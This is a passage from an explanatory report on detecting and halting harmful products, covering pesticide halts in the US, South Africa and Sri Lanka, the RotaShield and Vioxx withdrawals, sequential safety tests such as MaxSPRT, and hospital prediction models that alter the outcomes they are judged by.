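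That was almost enough, but the EPA rejected the limit because it would have been very difficult to enforce and nobody recorded how much each worker handled. The pesticide distributor would face the same problem. It can cut the dose it delivers to a district, but it can't see who mixes the product or whether they wear gloves.

The law required the EPA to weigh how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, what benefits continued use would bring, and how good its information was. The agency estimated that growers of crops such as bok choy and kale could lose up to 20% of their revenue, while consumers would hardly notice. The halt took effect as soon as it was signed, but getting the evidence had taken much longer. The EPA first demanded the thyroid study in 2013, and AMVAC submitted it in 2022.

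### Residues and leftover stock

A halt ends new deliveries, but the pesticide already on the land breaks down at its own pace. The usual measure is the half-life, the time in which half of the remaining chemical disappears. After a time t, the share left is

(1/2)^(t / half-life)

Chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide, has a half-life in soil of 7 to 120 days, according to the US National Pesticide Information Center. Less than 1% is left after seven weeks if the half-life is 7 days, but about 12% is left after a year if it is 120 days. DDT lasts far longer, with a half-life in soil of 2 to 15 years according to the CDC, so after ten years a field would still hold between 3% and 63% of what farmers had sprayed.

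The risk to people may fade sooner than the residue in the soil. Chlorpyrifos stays on the surface of plants for only 10 to 14 days, and farmworkers mostly touch the plants. DCPA on leaves, by contrast, could remain a concern for the EPA more than 40 days after spraying. The system should therefore estimate in advance how fast poisonings should fall for each product. If it expected an immediate fall and did not see one, it might wrongly clear the pesticide and resume its use.

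Leftover stock can keep a pesticide in use after sales stop. In August 2023 the EPA suspended the concentrated ingredient from which manufacturers make DCPA products, but its guidance allowed people to keep selling and using existing products. In April 2024 AMVAC said it had voluntarily stopped selling its product, but growers still had some and the label still allowed them to spray it. Only the emergency order that August prohibited its use, and AMVAC set up a programme to take the stock back.

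If farmers hold eight weeks' supply, halting deliveries alone may change nothing for eight weeks. The distributor also has to tell farmers to stop spraying, and it should probably buy back their stock, since people who have paid for a pesticide have a reason to use it. It can use its log to estimate roughly how much each farmer has left, by subtracting reported spraying from deliveries.

### DDT and malaria in South Africa

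Stopping a pesticide can also lead to deaths. From the 1940s South Africa controlled malaria largely by spraying DDT inside houses. *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012) reports that two provinces, KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga, replaced DDT with pyrethroids, another family of insecticides, in 1996 because communities disliked DDT. The evidence at the time suggested that one pyrethroid, deltamethrin, worked as well as DDT.

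Then *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that earlier spraying had apparently eradicated, came back with resistance to pyrethroids. Mail & Guardian's *DDT used to counter malaria in KZN* (2000) reported about 28,000 malaria cases in KwaZulu-Natal in 1999, twice as many as in 1998. An earlier Mail & Guardian article reported 11,223 for 1997. In 2000 the province had 41,786 of the 63,663 cases nationwide and 340 of the 453 deaths.

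KwaZulu-Natal brought DDT back in early 2000, but only for some houses. Between 1996 and 1999, spraying teams had used pyrethroids in every type of house, according to Maharaj, Mthembu and Sharp's *Impact of DDT re-introduction on malaria transmission in KwaZulu-Natal*. After the change, they used DDT in traditional houses of mud, reed or wood and kept pyrethroids for painted or plastered houses, where DDT leaves an ugly residue. In 2001 the province's malaria cases fell by 77% to 9,473, and national malaria deaths fell to 114.

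DDT may not account for all of this, because other things changed too. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* (Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues, 2005) dates the rise in cases from 1995, the year before the switch to pyrethroids. The malaria parasite was also becoming resistant to the standard drug, which by 2000 cured only 11% of patients in a trial. In January 2001 the province introduced a new drug that cured 99%. Spraying had begun across the border in southern Mozambique three months earlier.

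Researchers have also proposed climate and HIV as causes. Craig, Kleinschmidt and colleagues studied monthly counts from KwaZulu-Natal in *Exploring 30 years of malaria case data in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa* (2004). According to Barnes and colleagues, this line of work shows that climate explained differences from year to year, while only drug resistance and HIV tracked the longer trend. HIV can't explain the fall in malaria after 2000, because HIV infections kept rising. *Changes in malaria morbidity and mortality in Mpumalanga Province, South Africa* attributes that province's epidemic of 2000 to floods.

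Resistant mosquitoes very probably contributed to the surge in KwaZulu-Natal, and Sharp (2007) states that resistance made the spraying programme fail. How much they contributed is unclear. Barnes and colleagues write that the shares of the new drug and the better spraying "cannot be accurately apportioned", because the province introduced them close together to protect as many people as possible. With hundreds dying, that was surely right, since waiting a year between the two would have left more people sick, even though researchers would have learned more.

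Smaller studies can recover some of the lost knowledge. DDT killed all the resistant mosquitoes that researchers tested, and the drug trials compared cure rates directly. In north-western Thailand, infections fell by 47% within a year after a similar drug was introduced, with no change in mosquito control. If the new drug worked as well in KwaZulu-Natal, it would account for much of the fall there, but not all of it.

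A system that monitored only poisonings would have detected no harm from dropping DDT. It would also need to measure what the pesticide prevents, such as malaria or crop loss, and that harm can arrive late too. Pyrethroids on a wall have an accredited life of 3 to 6 months (Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues, 2008, *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control*). Houses would therefore still have some protection for the first months after a halt, and the halt might look harmless.

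### Sri Lanka's ban on fertiliser and pesticides

In April 2021 the Sri Lankan government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides overnight, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Overnight conversion to 'exclusively organic agriculture' in Sri Lanka* (2022) recounts. The government wanted to protect health and the environment. A shortage of foreign currency and high fertiliser prices also seemed to make it a good time for the ban, according to *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*, and the supply of organic fertiliser then fell short of demand.

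Crop yields fell over the next two seasons, food prices rose and farmers protested. The government partly reversed the ban in November and later gave up the policy. Sri Lanka usually grows enough rice for itself, but Global Press Journal reports that its rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 in 2021. It also reports that experts expected the harvest to shrink by about a third.

These losses are weak evidence of what a pesticide ban would do on its own, because a shortage of fertiliser and insect damage can each reduce yields without the other. Both bans also applied to the whole country from the same day, which left no districts for comparison. To separate the two effects, the government could have divided districts at random into four groups and withdrawn fertiliser from one, pesticides from another, both from a third and neither from the last. The distributor can use the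 same design if it needs to change a dose and a product together.

### Replacements that did harm in turn

Sri Lanka has also banned individual pesticides, mainly because people used them for suicide, and those bans went much better. Between 2008 and 2011, it phased out dimethoate, fenthion and paraquat, taking three years for each. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* found that the rate of pesticide suicides halved between 2011 and 2015, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while suicides by other methods rose by only 2%.

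But some of the insecticides that stayed on sale were also very dangerous. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* reports that two of them, carbosulfan and profenofos, accounted for 7% of pesticide suicides in a hospital study from 2002 to 2008 and 56% in rural data from 2011 to 2016. Part of that increase occurred because removing other poisons raises the share of deaths from those that remain. The bans probably saved many lives overall, but these two insecticides now accounted for the largest known share of pesticide suicides.

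Standard safety ratings would not have given the system enough warning. The World Health Organization rates pesticides largely by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* found that products with the same rating and similar uses differed widely in how often they killed people. Carbosulfan and profenofos were deadlier than average, which their rating did not show. A ban can even increase deaths if people switch to a more toxic product. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* suggests that bans on less toxic products may have had this effect.

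Chlorpyrifos became China's dominant insecticide after the country prohibited five highly toxic pesticides of the same chemical family, according to the UK government's *Chlorpyrifos draft risk profile*. In May 2025 governments agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos itself worldwide, with a long list of temporary exemptions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Because a replacement can also prove harmful, a distributor that changes products should treat the substitute as a new release, with its own small first stage and alarm.

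### Stopping in half the districts

Suppose that 40 districts together have 4 poisonings a week, against a background rate of 2. The distributor stops spraying in 20 districts chosen at random and continues in the other 20. If the pesticide causes the extra cases and those cases end as soon as spraying stops, the 20 unsprayed districts will together average 1 poisoning a week and the 20 sprayed districts will together average 2.

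After eight weeks the expected counts are 8 and 16. To judge the gap, divide it by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

Here a is the count in the stopped districts and b the count in the sprayed ones. For counts of 8 and 16, z is about 1.6. If spraying made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence is weak. After sixteen weeks the expected counts are 16 and 32, z is about 2.3, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. By then, about 16 extra people have fallen ill in the districts still sprayed.

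Residues slow the test because they can keep causing cases after the pesticide is stopped. If the extra cases continue for four weeks after the stop, the counts at sixteen weeks become 20 and 32, and z falls to 1.7. Leaving out those four weeks gives 12 and 24, and z rises to 2.0. The system should set the starting date for its count beforehand so that it can't pick whichever date gives the expected result.

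The table compares four choices over sixteen weeks, again assuming that the extra cases end at once.

| Choice | Extra poisonings | Expected counts | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spray all 40 districts | 32 | No comparison | None |
| Stop in 20 | 16 | 16 in stopped districts, 32 in sprayed | 2.3 |
| Stop in 30 | 8 | 24 in stopped districts, 16 in sprayed | 2.2 |
| Stop in all 40 | 0 | 64 in the sixteen weeks before, 32 after | 3.3 |

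Stopping in 30 of the 40 districts gives almost as strong a test as stopping in 20, with half as many poisonings. (With groups of unequal size, z compares the count in the sprayed districts with their proportional share of the total, which is 10 out of 40.) But with only ten sprayed districts, one with an unusual problem could distort the result.

Stopping a pesticide entirely appears to give the best protection, but comparing counts before and after the stop gives misleading evidence of whether it worked. The spraying season may have been about to end anyway. Alarms also go off after a run of bad weeks, so if the alarm was false, counts will fall back to normal whatever the distributor does, and the halt will seem to have worked. Comparing random groups would reveal this, because counts would fall in both.

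So the distributor can't fully protect people and also learn the cause as quickly. The right choice depends on the expected losses on each side. If the illness is a passing headache and a lost crop would mean hunger, a partial halt is defensible, as long as people in the sprayed districts know about the alarm. If the harm is death or damage to unborn children, the distributor should stop everywhere and look for the cause by other means. It could use blood tests, for example, which NPIC notes can detect the effects of chlorpyrifos and related insecticides in workers before symptoms appear.

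Governments halt products in some places and not others, though they usually don't choose the places at random. In 2014 Sri Lanka restricted sales of carbaryl, carbofuran and chlorpyrifos in five agricultural districts, according to *Acetylcholinesterase inhibitor insecticides related acute poisoning, availability and sales*. Farmers near a boundary may be able to buy the restricted products on the other side, which would weaken any comparison with neighboring districts.

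### When to restart

The simplest restart rule applies to the exclusion zone around a sprayer. According to the EPA, workers who have suspended spraying can resume only after people leave the zone. The rule works because workers can see when someone is in the zone and when they have left.

After a halt over illness, a fall in poisonings is a reason not to resume spraying in the same way. If poisonings fall in the districts that stopped spraying and stay high in those that continued, the pesticide is probably to blame, and resuming unchanged would bring the illness back. If poisonings stay high in both groups long after residues and stock have gone from the districts that stopped, something else is probably the cause and the case for restarting is good.

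Finding no difference is a poor reason to restart the pesticide early. In the example with 20 stopped districts, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would miss a real doubling about half the time after eight weeks and a quarter of the time after sixteen.

Submission of missing data is another weak condition for restarting a pesticide's use, because a restart should depend on what the data show. The EPA lifted its 2023 suspension of DCPA after three months because AMVAC had supplied the missing data. Nine months later, the agency banned the product as an imminent hazard.

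If the pesticide was to blame, the distributor needs to address the cause, such as by using a safer product or a wider buffer zone, and should try the revision in a few districts first. Suppose it restarts in 20 random districts with a normal rate of 1 poisoning a week. The CUSUM test described earlier would take about 12 weeks to detect a return to 2 a week, on top of the four weeks for onset and reporting. If the revision removed only half the extra harm, leaving a rate of 1.5, a test designed for that smaller rise would take about 43 weeks. The distributor would therefore need to wait most of a year before treating the revision as a success, or find a more sensitive harm signal.

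Someone also has to make sure that a halt does not last forever through neglect. The EPA's emergency order took effect immediately. The manufacturer could demand a hearing, which would normally start within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The order would have expired if the agency had not started the permanent cancellation process within 90 days. A distributor could copy the immediate halt, the quick hearing and the deadline, but should not let the halt expire automatically, because an automated system might then resume spraying without anyone having reviewed the case. If people miss the deadline, the system should keep the halt in place and refer the decision to someone more senior.

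## Vaccines and drugs: from the first reports to withdrawal

Drug regulators have much the same problem as the pesticide distributor. A new vaccine or drug goes to millions of people, some of them fall ill soon afterwards, and most of those would have fallen ill anyway. Trials before approval can't resolve this because they are too small to reveal rare harms. Kulldorff and Silva (2015) note in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* that trials may also leave out frail people who later take the product. Regulators therefore keep monitoring the product after it goes on sale, and two well-documented withdrawals show what takes time in that process.

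### Volunteered reports and medical records

Volunteered reports are the older kind of evidence. In the United States, doctors, patients and parents can report illnesses that follow a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. Because VAERS covers the whole country and accepts reports of any illness, it can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for.

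A report shows only that somebody fell ill after a dose. The database doesn't count the people who stayed well, so it gives no rate of illness, and it has no comparison group. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. Reactions that are also common illnesses are especially easy to miss, because a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis doesn't look like a side effect.

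The other kind of evidence comes from medical records that link each person's vaccinations or prescriptions to later diagnoses. The best-known example for vaccines is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC and several US healthcare organisations set up in 1990. According to HCSRN's *Vaccine Safety Datalink*, 11 of the project's 13 member sites supply electronic health records. These records include people who stayed well, and a case counts even if nobody suspected the vaccine.

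But they cover fewer people than a national reporting system, and they miss illnesses that never reach a doctor and drugs that people buy without a prescription. Their data can also reach researchers six months to a year late, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018). And people who take a drug usually differ from people who don't, the same problem the distributor has with its districts.

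### RotaShield

On 31 August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which is a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* reports that in trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into the next, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control groups. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the label mentioned it and officials knew to look for intussusception.

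According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999, compared with four for all other vaccines combined in the previous eight years. The CDC alerted its advisory committee on 17 June. By early July there were 15 reports, and on 16 July the agency recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine. The manufacturer recalled it that autumn, after larger studies had confirmed the harm.

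Fifteen reports were not obviously too many. About 51 in every 100,000 infants had intussusception each year before the vaccine existed, and infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June. The number of cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose was therefore

1,500,000 × (1/52) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15

Among infants vaccinated by then, VAERS had reports of only 11 cases that began within a week of a dose. A system that compared reports with the expected number and ignored under-reporting would have found nothing wrong. If doctors had reported half of all cases, the true number would have been 22, which would have been suspicious but not conclusive.

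The CDC also looked at timing and medical records. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, but parents and doctors may be more likely to report an illness that starts soon after a vaccination. At the health provider Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the age-adjusted rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants. But that estimate was based on a single case, and its margin of error ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota found a similar rate from three cases.

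CDC acknowledged that none of this was proof. It acted because three weak sources agreed and because postponing vaccination would do little harm, since rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then. The pesticide distributor would have an equally easy choice if its alarm went off just after harvest.

The later studies left little doubt that the vaccine raised the risk of intussusception. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who did not, and found that the risk three to seven days after the first dose was 37 times the normal risk. Another followed 463,277 children and put it at 30 times. The margins of error were wide, from about 9 to 110 times across the two studies, but even the low end was well above 1, which would mean no added risk.

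CDC estimates that the vaccine caused one extra case of intussusception for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants who received it. At Kaiser, vaccinated infants had received an average of 1.7 doses. If the same was true nationally, about 880,000 infants received the vaccine and it caused roughly 80 to 180 cases.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on where the infant lives. Rotavirus killed about 20 young children a year in the United States at the time, and about 600,000 worldwide. Halting vaccination was plainly right for American infants, but it could have been wrong in a country where many infants die of diarrhoea.

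### Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller that Merck sold from May 1999, mainly for arthritis. The VIGOR trial compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients, mainly to see which did less damage to the stomach and bowel. Merck submitted the results to the FDA in June 2000. They showed 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen, a relative risk of 5.00 with a margin of error from 1.68 to 20.13.

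VIGOR had no placebo group, so the gap could have arisen because Vioxx caused heart attacks or because naproxen prevented them. The published article presented it as a benefit of naproxen. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that regulators in Australia and overseas were prepared to accept this explanation.

The article also left out three of the 20 heart attacks. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), by the editors of the journal that published the article, reports that at least two of the article's authors knew about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The omission made the danger look confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin because of their medical history. But it lowered the overall relative risk only from 5.00 to 4.25, so the explanation about naproxen probably did more harm.

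That explanation would require naproxen to prevent 80% of heart attacks, because only then would a harmless drug look five times as dangerous. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled observational studies and found that naproxen prevented about 14%, which would make a harmless drug look only 1.16 times as dangerous. Even at 25%, the top of the margin of error, the figure would be 1.33, still below the 1.68 at the bottom of VIGOR's range.

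The same analysis pooled the randomised trials of Vioxx as their results accumulated. By the end of 2000, the relative risk of a heart attack was 2.30, with little sign that it depended on whether Vioxx was compared with naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. The analysis concludes that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier. That conclusion benefits from hindsight, since some of the naproxen studies may not have existed in 2000. But regulators could have demanded such studies at once. Instead, the main change was a warning on the label in April 2002.

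The second trial, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. It gave 1,287 patients Vioxx and 1,299 a placebo, so naproxen could not explain a difference between the groups. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, a relative risk of 1.92. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. It did so without input from FDA, according to the agency's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* reports that Merck's chief executive said the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label.

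The two products lost time at different stages.

| Stage | RotaShield | Vioxx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From first use to harm | Mostly 3 to 7 days | Disputed, probably months |
| From sale to serious evidence | 9 months, to the tenth report | 13 months, to VIGOR |
| From serious evidence to a halt | 6 weeks | 51 months |

Most of the delay in withdrawing RotaShield was spent waiting for reports. For Vioxx, about four fifths of the delay came after a randomised trial had found the harm, while people argued about the cause or did not pursue it.

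The harm from Vioxx may take a long time to appear, which would explain a little of the wait, but the evidence is mixed. In APPROVe, the two groups had similar rates of these events for the first 18 months. But VIGOR found an excess after an average of only eight months of follow-up, and the pooled trials showed no clear link between trial length and risk.

Nobody knows how many people the delay harmed. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply the excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe by the 80 million people who used Vioxx, which gives about 1.3 million. That is probably much too high, because many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks and APPROVe's patients were meant to take Vioxx for three years. Even a tenth of that figure would be about 130,000 heart attacks or strokes.

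### Whether medical records would have caught Vioxx sooner

Several researchers have used medical records from the Vioxx years to study when the drug's harm could have been detected. Patadia and colleagues used European records covering about 30 million people and found a relative risk of 4.5 by the third quarter of 2000. That figure may be partly bias, because their method did not correct for other differences between people who took Vioxx and people who didn't. In the World Health Organization's database of voluntary reports, the signal did not cross the study's threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after Vioxx had been withdrawn.

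Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared two designs for studying Vioxx in British records. The first matched patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who did not, and needed three years of data to find a significant effect. The second, a case-crossover design, looked only at patients who had such an event. It compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods, which removes fixed differences between people, such as sex or genes. It found an effect after two years.

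Over the whole period, the first design gave an 18% increase in risk and the second 83%. The case-crossover design exaggerates the risk of a drug whose sales are growing, because patients are then more likely to be taking it in the later period than in the earlier one, whether or not it harms them. Vioxx sales presumably grew in its first two years, so part of the early signal could come from this. An automated system would need a study design chosen before the results are known.

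An earlier signal from records also might not have changed much. VIGOR was a randomised trial, which is stronger evidence than any of these studies, yet people explained it away. A deadline might have helped more. The FDA could have accepted the naproxen explanation for, say, six months and required a halt unless new evidence supported it by then.

### Reports that follow the news

The first public warning about a product changes how many people report harm from it. VAERS had 15 reports about RotaShield in early July 1999. By the end of the year it had 112, all for illnesses that began before mid-August. CDC counts 98 of these as confirmed by medical records or doctors, so most of the late reports were real cases that nobody had reported at the time.

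The effect was even larger for Vioxx. Of the 2,422 heart attacks that Patadia and colleagues found in the World Health Organization's database, 93% happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk became public. The largest increases in new reports came in 2006 and 2008, years after the drug left the market. Lawsuits may have prompted some of those reports.

A system that counted reports by arrival date would register a sharp rise in harm after it stopped the product, and might infer that the halt had failed. It should count by date of illness instead. Even then, a product in the news will look worse beside its competitors because a larger share of its cases will be reported.

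### The maximised sequential probability ratio test

The Vaccine Safety Datalink tests its records every week as they accumulate, a practice called rapid cycle analysis. It usually uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which, like the CUSUM test described earlier, compares how well two rates of illness fit the data. With CUSUM, analysts must specify the harmful rate in advance, but nobody knows how much a new vaccine might raise the rate of illness. MaxSPRT therefore uses whichever raised rate best fits the data.

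Let μ be the number of cases to expect so far if the vaccine is harmless, given how many people have received it and their ages. Let c be the number of cases that have occurred within a set number of days after a dose. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by RR, the logarithm of the ratio between the two Poisson probabilities is

(1 − RR)μ + c ln RR

This is largest when RR equals c/μ, and putting that value in gives the test's score:

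LLR = μ − c + c ln(c/μ)

The score is zero if c is no larger than μ. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a critical value. If μ reaches a limit T first, surveillance ends without an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva calculate critical values that keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole surveillance period at 5%.

Suppose that recipients of a harmless vaccine would have one case a month, and that T is 20. If an alarm requires at least three cases, the critical value is 3.29.

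| Month | Expected cases so far (μ) | Observed cases so far (c) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 3.51, alarm |

When the alarm goes off, the vaccine appears to multiply the risk by 12/5, or 2.4. This is probably an overestimate, because an alarm is more likely just after an unlucky run.

Without the minimum of three cases, the critical value would be 3.63, and a single case among people vaccinated in about the first seven hours would raise an alarm. Ruling out such early alarms leaves more of the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm for later, so the critical value can fall to 3.29. In the example, a test without the minimum would still not have raised an alarm in month 5.

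Kulldorff and Silva find that the minimum improves speed and sensitivity. If the vaccine doubles the risk and T is 20, a test with no minimum detects the increase 92.1% of the time, after an average of 6.96 months in the example's units. With a minimum of three, the detection rate rises to 93.6% and the average time falls to 6.62 months. With a minimum of six, they are 94.8% and 6.57 months. With a minimum of ten, detection is no faster than with no minimum. They recommend a minimum of three to six.

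*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports a replay of MaxSPRT on the records of about eight million members of US health plans. The method detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs that should have been harmless. This is a good result, but from a small test of seven drugs.

### A false result about seizures

The 5% accounts only for chance. While developing their method, the Datalink's researchers tried it on two kinds of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Earlier studies had led them to expect fewer seizures after the newer, acellular kind, but *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the older vaccine appeared safer in the test.

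The researchers looked at the raw data from each site. Recorded seizures had changed strongly over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. The newer vaccine was in use when the records were more complete, so the analysis wrongly attributed the additional recorded seizures to it. This was a trial run, but an automatic system that acted on the result could have switched children back to the older vaccine, which caused more seizures.

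Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) reviewed the Datalink's experience and found that some causes of false signals could be prevented but others will occur in any such system. Old records also change as clinics correct them or add late entries. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume the data used in earlier tests stay fixed.

### Finding the group at risk from reports alone

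Medical records are not always available, and AI systems outside medicine rarely have anything like them. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) ask what volunteered reports can establish by themselves. Their test checks whether some group, such as young men, makes up a larger share of the reports than of the product's users. It doesn't estimate how many people the product harms.

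Let r be the group's share of reports and p its share of users. For a chosen factor β, such as 2, the test compares two hypotheses:

- Null hypothesis: r < βp
- Alternative: r > βp

A group can be overrepresented because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues assume that the group files at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the whole population does. The group's relative risk, its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is then at least β/b.

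The ratio r/p equals the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. A reporting rate is the rate of harm times the number of reports per case, so r/p is at most the relative risk times b. If r/p is at least β, the relative risk is therefore at least β/b. For example, if a group accounts for 1.75 times its expected share of reports and has at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per case, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

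The weak point is b, because it can't be estimated from reports alone. Suppose farmworkers are 10% of the people exposed to the pesticide and file 30% of the poisoning reports. If they report as readily as everyone else, their risk is three times the average. But if a nurse visits the farms and makes their cases three times as likely as the average case to reach the database, the same reports are consistent with no extra risk.

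Dai and colleagues replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They tested 29 groups by age and sex, with a 10% chance of any false alarm. Their preferred test keeps a running score for each group, which rises when a report comes from that group and falls when one comes from another group. With β at 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With β at 3, which supports a much stronger conclusion, flagging the young men took 13 days longer, until 5 April, after 80 reports.

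These dates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. Young men are also more prone to it even without vaccination, so their overrepresentation does not prove that the vaccine caused the excess, but investigators can use it to decide whose records to examine first.

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues used mortgage applications to three large US lenders in 2019. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated them for 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Because they had the full data, they could check whether the groups they flagged had more unfair refusals.

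When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the preferred test with β at 1.2 needed an average of 638 reports, and the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of 1.70. When applicants in the worst financial health complained most, it needed only 403 reports, and the first flagged group's relative risk was 1.65. So misleading reports made the alarm faster and slightly less accurate. In the second case, some groups reported up to 2.7 times as readily as average, so the formula guarantees only a relative risk of at least 1.2/2.7, or 0.44. Because this is below 1, it doesn't guarantee that a flagged group was harmed. The actual relative risk was much higher than this minimum, but it might not be with other data.

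With a higher β, the test needed more reports to raise an alarm. At 1.8, when healthy applicants complained most, it needed about 16,400, and in one run out of 100 it had raised no alarm after 40,000. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low β and increasing it as reports accumulate.

### Who suspends a product

As of 2026, computers do much of the routine work in this kind of surveillance. They extract the records, count cases, calculate how many cases to expect and run the sequential tests. For example, *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes how South Korean researchers applied MaxSPRT to COVID-19 vaccines month by month.

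People then investigate the alarm. Yih and colleagues call it indispensable to read patients' charts, adjust for other differences between groups and check whether cases cluster at a particular time after the dose. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that a larger study often follows because the early data are too few to rule out other causes. In VAERS, an unusual number of reports also leads to further investigation and public notices, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026).

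Some medical software can change its own settings, but a regulator or manufacturer still decides, with good reason, whether to suspend a vaccine or drug. A simple automatic rule would not have flagged RotaShield, which had fewer reports than expected, and might have wrongly flagged the newer whooping cough vaccine because record-keeping had improved. But people who had the results of a randomised trial still left Vioxx on sale for four years.

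A recent case, involving the vaccine Ixchiq, went faster. Ixchiq protects against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease. In May 2025, US health agencies recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over after reports of serious illness among older recipients. The FDA lifted the pause in early August and strengthened the warnings on the label. About two weeks later, after further reports of chikungunya-like illness, the FDA suspended the vaccine's US licence for everyone.

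## Hospital algorithms that change the outcomes they are judged by

A hospital prediction model often changes the outcome it predicts straight away, because doctors give extra care to the patients it flags. If that care prevents the illness, the prediction looks wrong. This is an example of performativity, since the model's advice has shaped the data that people use to judge it. By contrast, a vaccine surveillance system doesn't change the illnesses it counts until somebody acts on an alarm.

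### A correct warning that looks like an error

Hospitals use models to predict which patients will come back unexpectedly within 30 days of going home. Suppose such a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 40% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others would return. The hospital gives every flagged patient an early follow-up appointment, which lowers their risk to 10%.

| Patients | Number | Would return without follow-up | Actually return |
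| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 60 |

The warnings have halved readmissions. But 180 of the 200 flagged patients were not readmitted, so in the records the model seems to be right about only 10% of the patients it flags. For 60 of those 180, the warning was correct and looks like an error because the hospital acted in time to prevent a readmission.

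A system that retrained on these records would learn to stop warning. Suppose it retrains every year on the previous year's records and flags any group in which more than 20% of patients returned. After the first year, the high-risk group's return rate is 10%, so the system stops flagging it, the hospital stops the appointments, and 80 patients return. The rate is now 40%, so the warnings resume. Returns from this group alternate between 20 and 80 a year, averaging 50. If the system instead trained on all past records, including one year from before the model existed, it would drop its warnings only one year in three, and returns would average 40 a year. The pesticide distributor would make the same mistake if it cut the dose where it expected poisonings, saw few poisonings there, and concluded that the full dose was safe.

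To tell whether the appointments lowered flagged patients' risk, the hospital needs a comparison group of flagged patients without follow-up. Recording who had an appointment and training the model to predict the risk with and without one would not be enough, because every flagged patient had an appointment and the records contain no similar patients who went without. The records would look the same if the flagged patients' risk had been 10% all along and the appointments did nothing.

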